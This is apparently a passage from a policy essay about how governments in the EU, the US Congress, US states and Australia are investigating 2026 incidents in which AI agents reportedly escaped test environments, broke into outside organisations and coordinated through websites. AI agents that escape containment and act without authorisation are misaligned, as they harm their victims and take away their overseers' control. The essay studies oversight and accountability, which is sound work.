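Constantin reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents about their agents' break-ins, but that the Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

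Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission was preparing to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was "currently assessing the replies". Bloomberg's sources said it had asked whether the agents had hit any organisations based in the EU.

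Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Office could get around the AI Act's disputed exemption for research by treating the break-ins as evidence that the companies had failed to assess the risks of their internal research. If that argument succeeds, the Office could examine the companies' management as well as their models, which METR and Redwood had no mandate to do.

The Act lets the Office evaluate a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, when a company's documents are not enough to judge whether the company complies. Its articles on information requests and evaluations do not provide for sworn testimony from employees or require the Office to publish what it learns. The companies' answers could therefore help European officials a great deal without anyone else learning what happened.

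### Letters from Congress

Members of Congress have asked many of their questions publicly. On 31 July, Ogles and Ramirez (2026), the Republican chairman and senior Democrat of the House cybersecurity subcommittee, wrote to OpenAI about the limits of its safeguards and the security of its test environments. In a letter published by Rep. Casar's office, Casar and fellow Democrats complained that OpenAI had not released the relevant logs, and called for hearings and a full investigation. They could not order a hearing themselves. As The Next Web explains, a Republican chair must agree to one, and a letter gets results only if the company is willing to answer.

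Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a subcommittee, announced in a letter on 9 September that it would investigate OpenAI's role in the attack. Solender and Curi first obtained the letter for *OpenAI faces GOP-led Senate investigation into Hugging Face breach* (2026). Reuters' *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Hawley cited "new, disturbing evidence". *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) reports that he asked 16 questions and set a deadline of 1 October. CyberScoop reported that he also accused OpenAI of leaving important details out of its technical report.

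Blumenthal, a Democrat, wrote separately and asked for answers by 24 September. His questions would make a good start to a subpoena. He asked for a list of every incident in which agents had escaped containment and acted without authorisation, and of every website they had used to coordinate. He also asked whether OpenAI had denied METR and Redwood any information, when it had told its Safety and Security Committee about the breaches, and whether the company or its board had rejected any of the committee's recommendations.

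Blumenthal writes in the letter that the researchers who investigated the German wiki suggested OpenAI knew about the agents' activity there by June and took steps to cut off their access. If so, the company did not disclose the activity for more than two months. A dated internal message could show when OpenAI knew, but so far nobody outside the company seems to have obtained one.

METR's president testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September, the day before Hawley's deadline. Senators got a public account from an outside expert, but METR knew only what companies had agreed to show it. OpenAI's answers to the two senators do not appear to be public, and there is no public sign that Hawley's subcommittee has subpoenaed the company's records. Before the November elections, House Democrats were planning a select committee on AI with subpoena power if they won the chamber. LaCasse reports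 that Democrats on committees that already oversee AI could resist the plan.

Australia's parliament has so far made more documents public, namely the emails and messages about the Medicare breach. But these came from the government's files, so they reveal little about what OpenAI's staff said to one another before warning Services Australia.

### State attorneys general

A state attorney general can usually demand documents under consumer-protection law before deciding whether to sue. OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026), an AI-generated summary in its incident monitor, states that Alabama opened an official investigation after the summer's incidents. The investigation's results do not seem to be public. In September, Arnold and Llerena mentioned interest from other attorneys general, but this has not led to published findings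 either.

Consumer-protection law is an awkward basis for such an investigation. It works best when a company has misled its customers, for instance by advertising safeguards it did not have. An attorney general would find it harder to use against a company that had told customers nothing about its internal tests.

States could create a more suitable process for investigating AI incidents. Fox-Sowell's *Should states treat AI incidents like aviation accidents, and investigate?* describes an Aspen Institute framework that would give them a clear one. LaCasse reports that California has passed two laws that may increase the supply of qualified people. One requires a state agency to designate independent organisations to assess the risks of new frontier models. The other sets up a register of AI auditors by 2029, but neither law creates a state investigator with subpoena power.

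### Capacity, duplication and secrecy

A new agency would struggle to hire people who can follow an AI agent's actions through thousands of pages, because it would compete with companies that pay several times a federal salary. But it would not need many at first. The National Transportation Safety Board has only about 400 employees and draws on engineers from the companies involved in an accident. The new agency could take two or three serious cases a year, leave routine break-ins to the developers, and hire outside experts for each case. It would have to choose the cases itself, because a developer that could influence the choice would favor cases that showed its rivals' mistakes.

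The objection about duplication is stronger than it was in the spring. By the end of September, OpenAI had received overlapping questions about its agents from both houses of Congress and the Australian government, and the AI Office's incident requests followed in October. Answering each separately leaves a company with fewer engineers to fix the problem. Arnold and Llerena would give one agency priority, as the NTSB has over other federal investigations, but American law cannot require the EU or Australia to wait.

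Priority may also be less necessary than in aviation, because two agencies can study exact copies of the same log at the same time, which they could not do with an engine that has to be taken apart. If several authorities could consult a single preserved set of evidence under the same confidentiality rules, the company would have less work and victims would not have to wait years.

*AI Has Found a New Way Into Aviation Crash Investigations* (Smits, 2026) explains that federal law restricts the release of cockpit recordings, so the NTSB normally publishes written transcripts instead. While investigating the crash of UPS flight 2976, the board inadvertently published an image showing the frequencies in a recording, and people used AI to reconstruct the sound from it. Michigan Public's *The NTSB tries to keep cockpit audio recordings private* (2026) reports that the board temporarily took down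 public documents from thousands of investigations.

An AI investigator could make the same kind of mistake by publishing agents' messages that look harmless. The messages might help a competitor's model work out how the developer trained the agents, or help a criminal reconstruct an attack. The investigator could reduce this risk by reading the most sensitive material on the company's premises and, before publishing a report, testing what a capable model could infer from it.

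### Self-incrimination and politics

In the United States, people have a constitutional right to refuse to incriminate themselves, but companies do not. OpenAI could not use it to withhold logs, but an engineer who had let a test continue could refuse to answer questions. Blumenthal suggests in his letter that the attack "could be considered a federal crime", so an engineer's lawyer might well advise silence. The government can promise not to use someone's testimony against them. This would often be worthwhile if the aim is to learn why a safeguard failed, but less so if the witness had knowingly covered up a break-in.

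Companies worry more about civil suits. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute warns in *Calls Grow For A Federal AI Incident Database* that mandatory reporting could expose them to lawsuits that use the reported data against them. Supporters reply that a company can cite its participation as evidence of reasonable care. Copying the NTSB's rule would address part of the worry by keeping the investigator's conclusions out of damages cases. The rule should not cover the underlying logs, which victims may need as evidence.

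The NTSB's relationship with the police is harder to copy. If the US attorney general decides that an intentional criminal act may have caused an accident, the board must give priority to the FBI. This rarely happens with plane crashes, but almost every serious AI agent incident of 2026 involved unauthorised access to a computer. Congress would need to specify whether an agent's break-in counts as an intentional crime when no person intended it. Otherwise the new investigator could lose priority in the cases it was created to investigate.

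Politicians could also misuse an investigator to punish a company they disliked or protect one they favoured. Fixed triggers help because officials cannot demand a company's records until there has been an incident. A board with members from both parties also helps. For example, the law allows no more than three of the NTSB's five members to belong to the same party. This protection is only partial, since President Trump was able to remove the board's vice-chair, Alvin Brown, in 2025 before Brown's term ended.

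The EU also faces political pressure from outside. The Next Web reports that Trump threatened it with "substantial" tariffs after it fined Google $1 billion in July under a law other than the AI Act. The US government may call any AI Office fine on OpenAI or Anthropic an attack on American companies, but critics may suspect that the threat worked if the office doesn't fine them. Outsiders could judge the decision better if the office published its reasons and the facts it had established, but the AI Act leaves much of this to the Commission's discretion.
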